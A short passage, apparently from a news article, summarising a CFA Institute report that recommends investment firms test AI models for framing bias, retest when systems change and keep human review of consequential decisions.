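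The CFA Institute's report goes further than any of these, recommending that investment firms systematically vary the framing of their prompts, measure how much the output changes over repeated tests and document the thresholds they consider acceptable. It also recommends retesting when models, tools or data change, and human review of consequential decisions. Following these recommendations is voluntary. Firms also have reason to test whatever remedy they choose, because in the CFA Institute's own experiment, defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it, while having a person rewrite the prompt to include both the positive and the negative view reduced it most.
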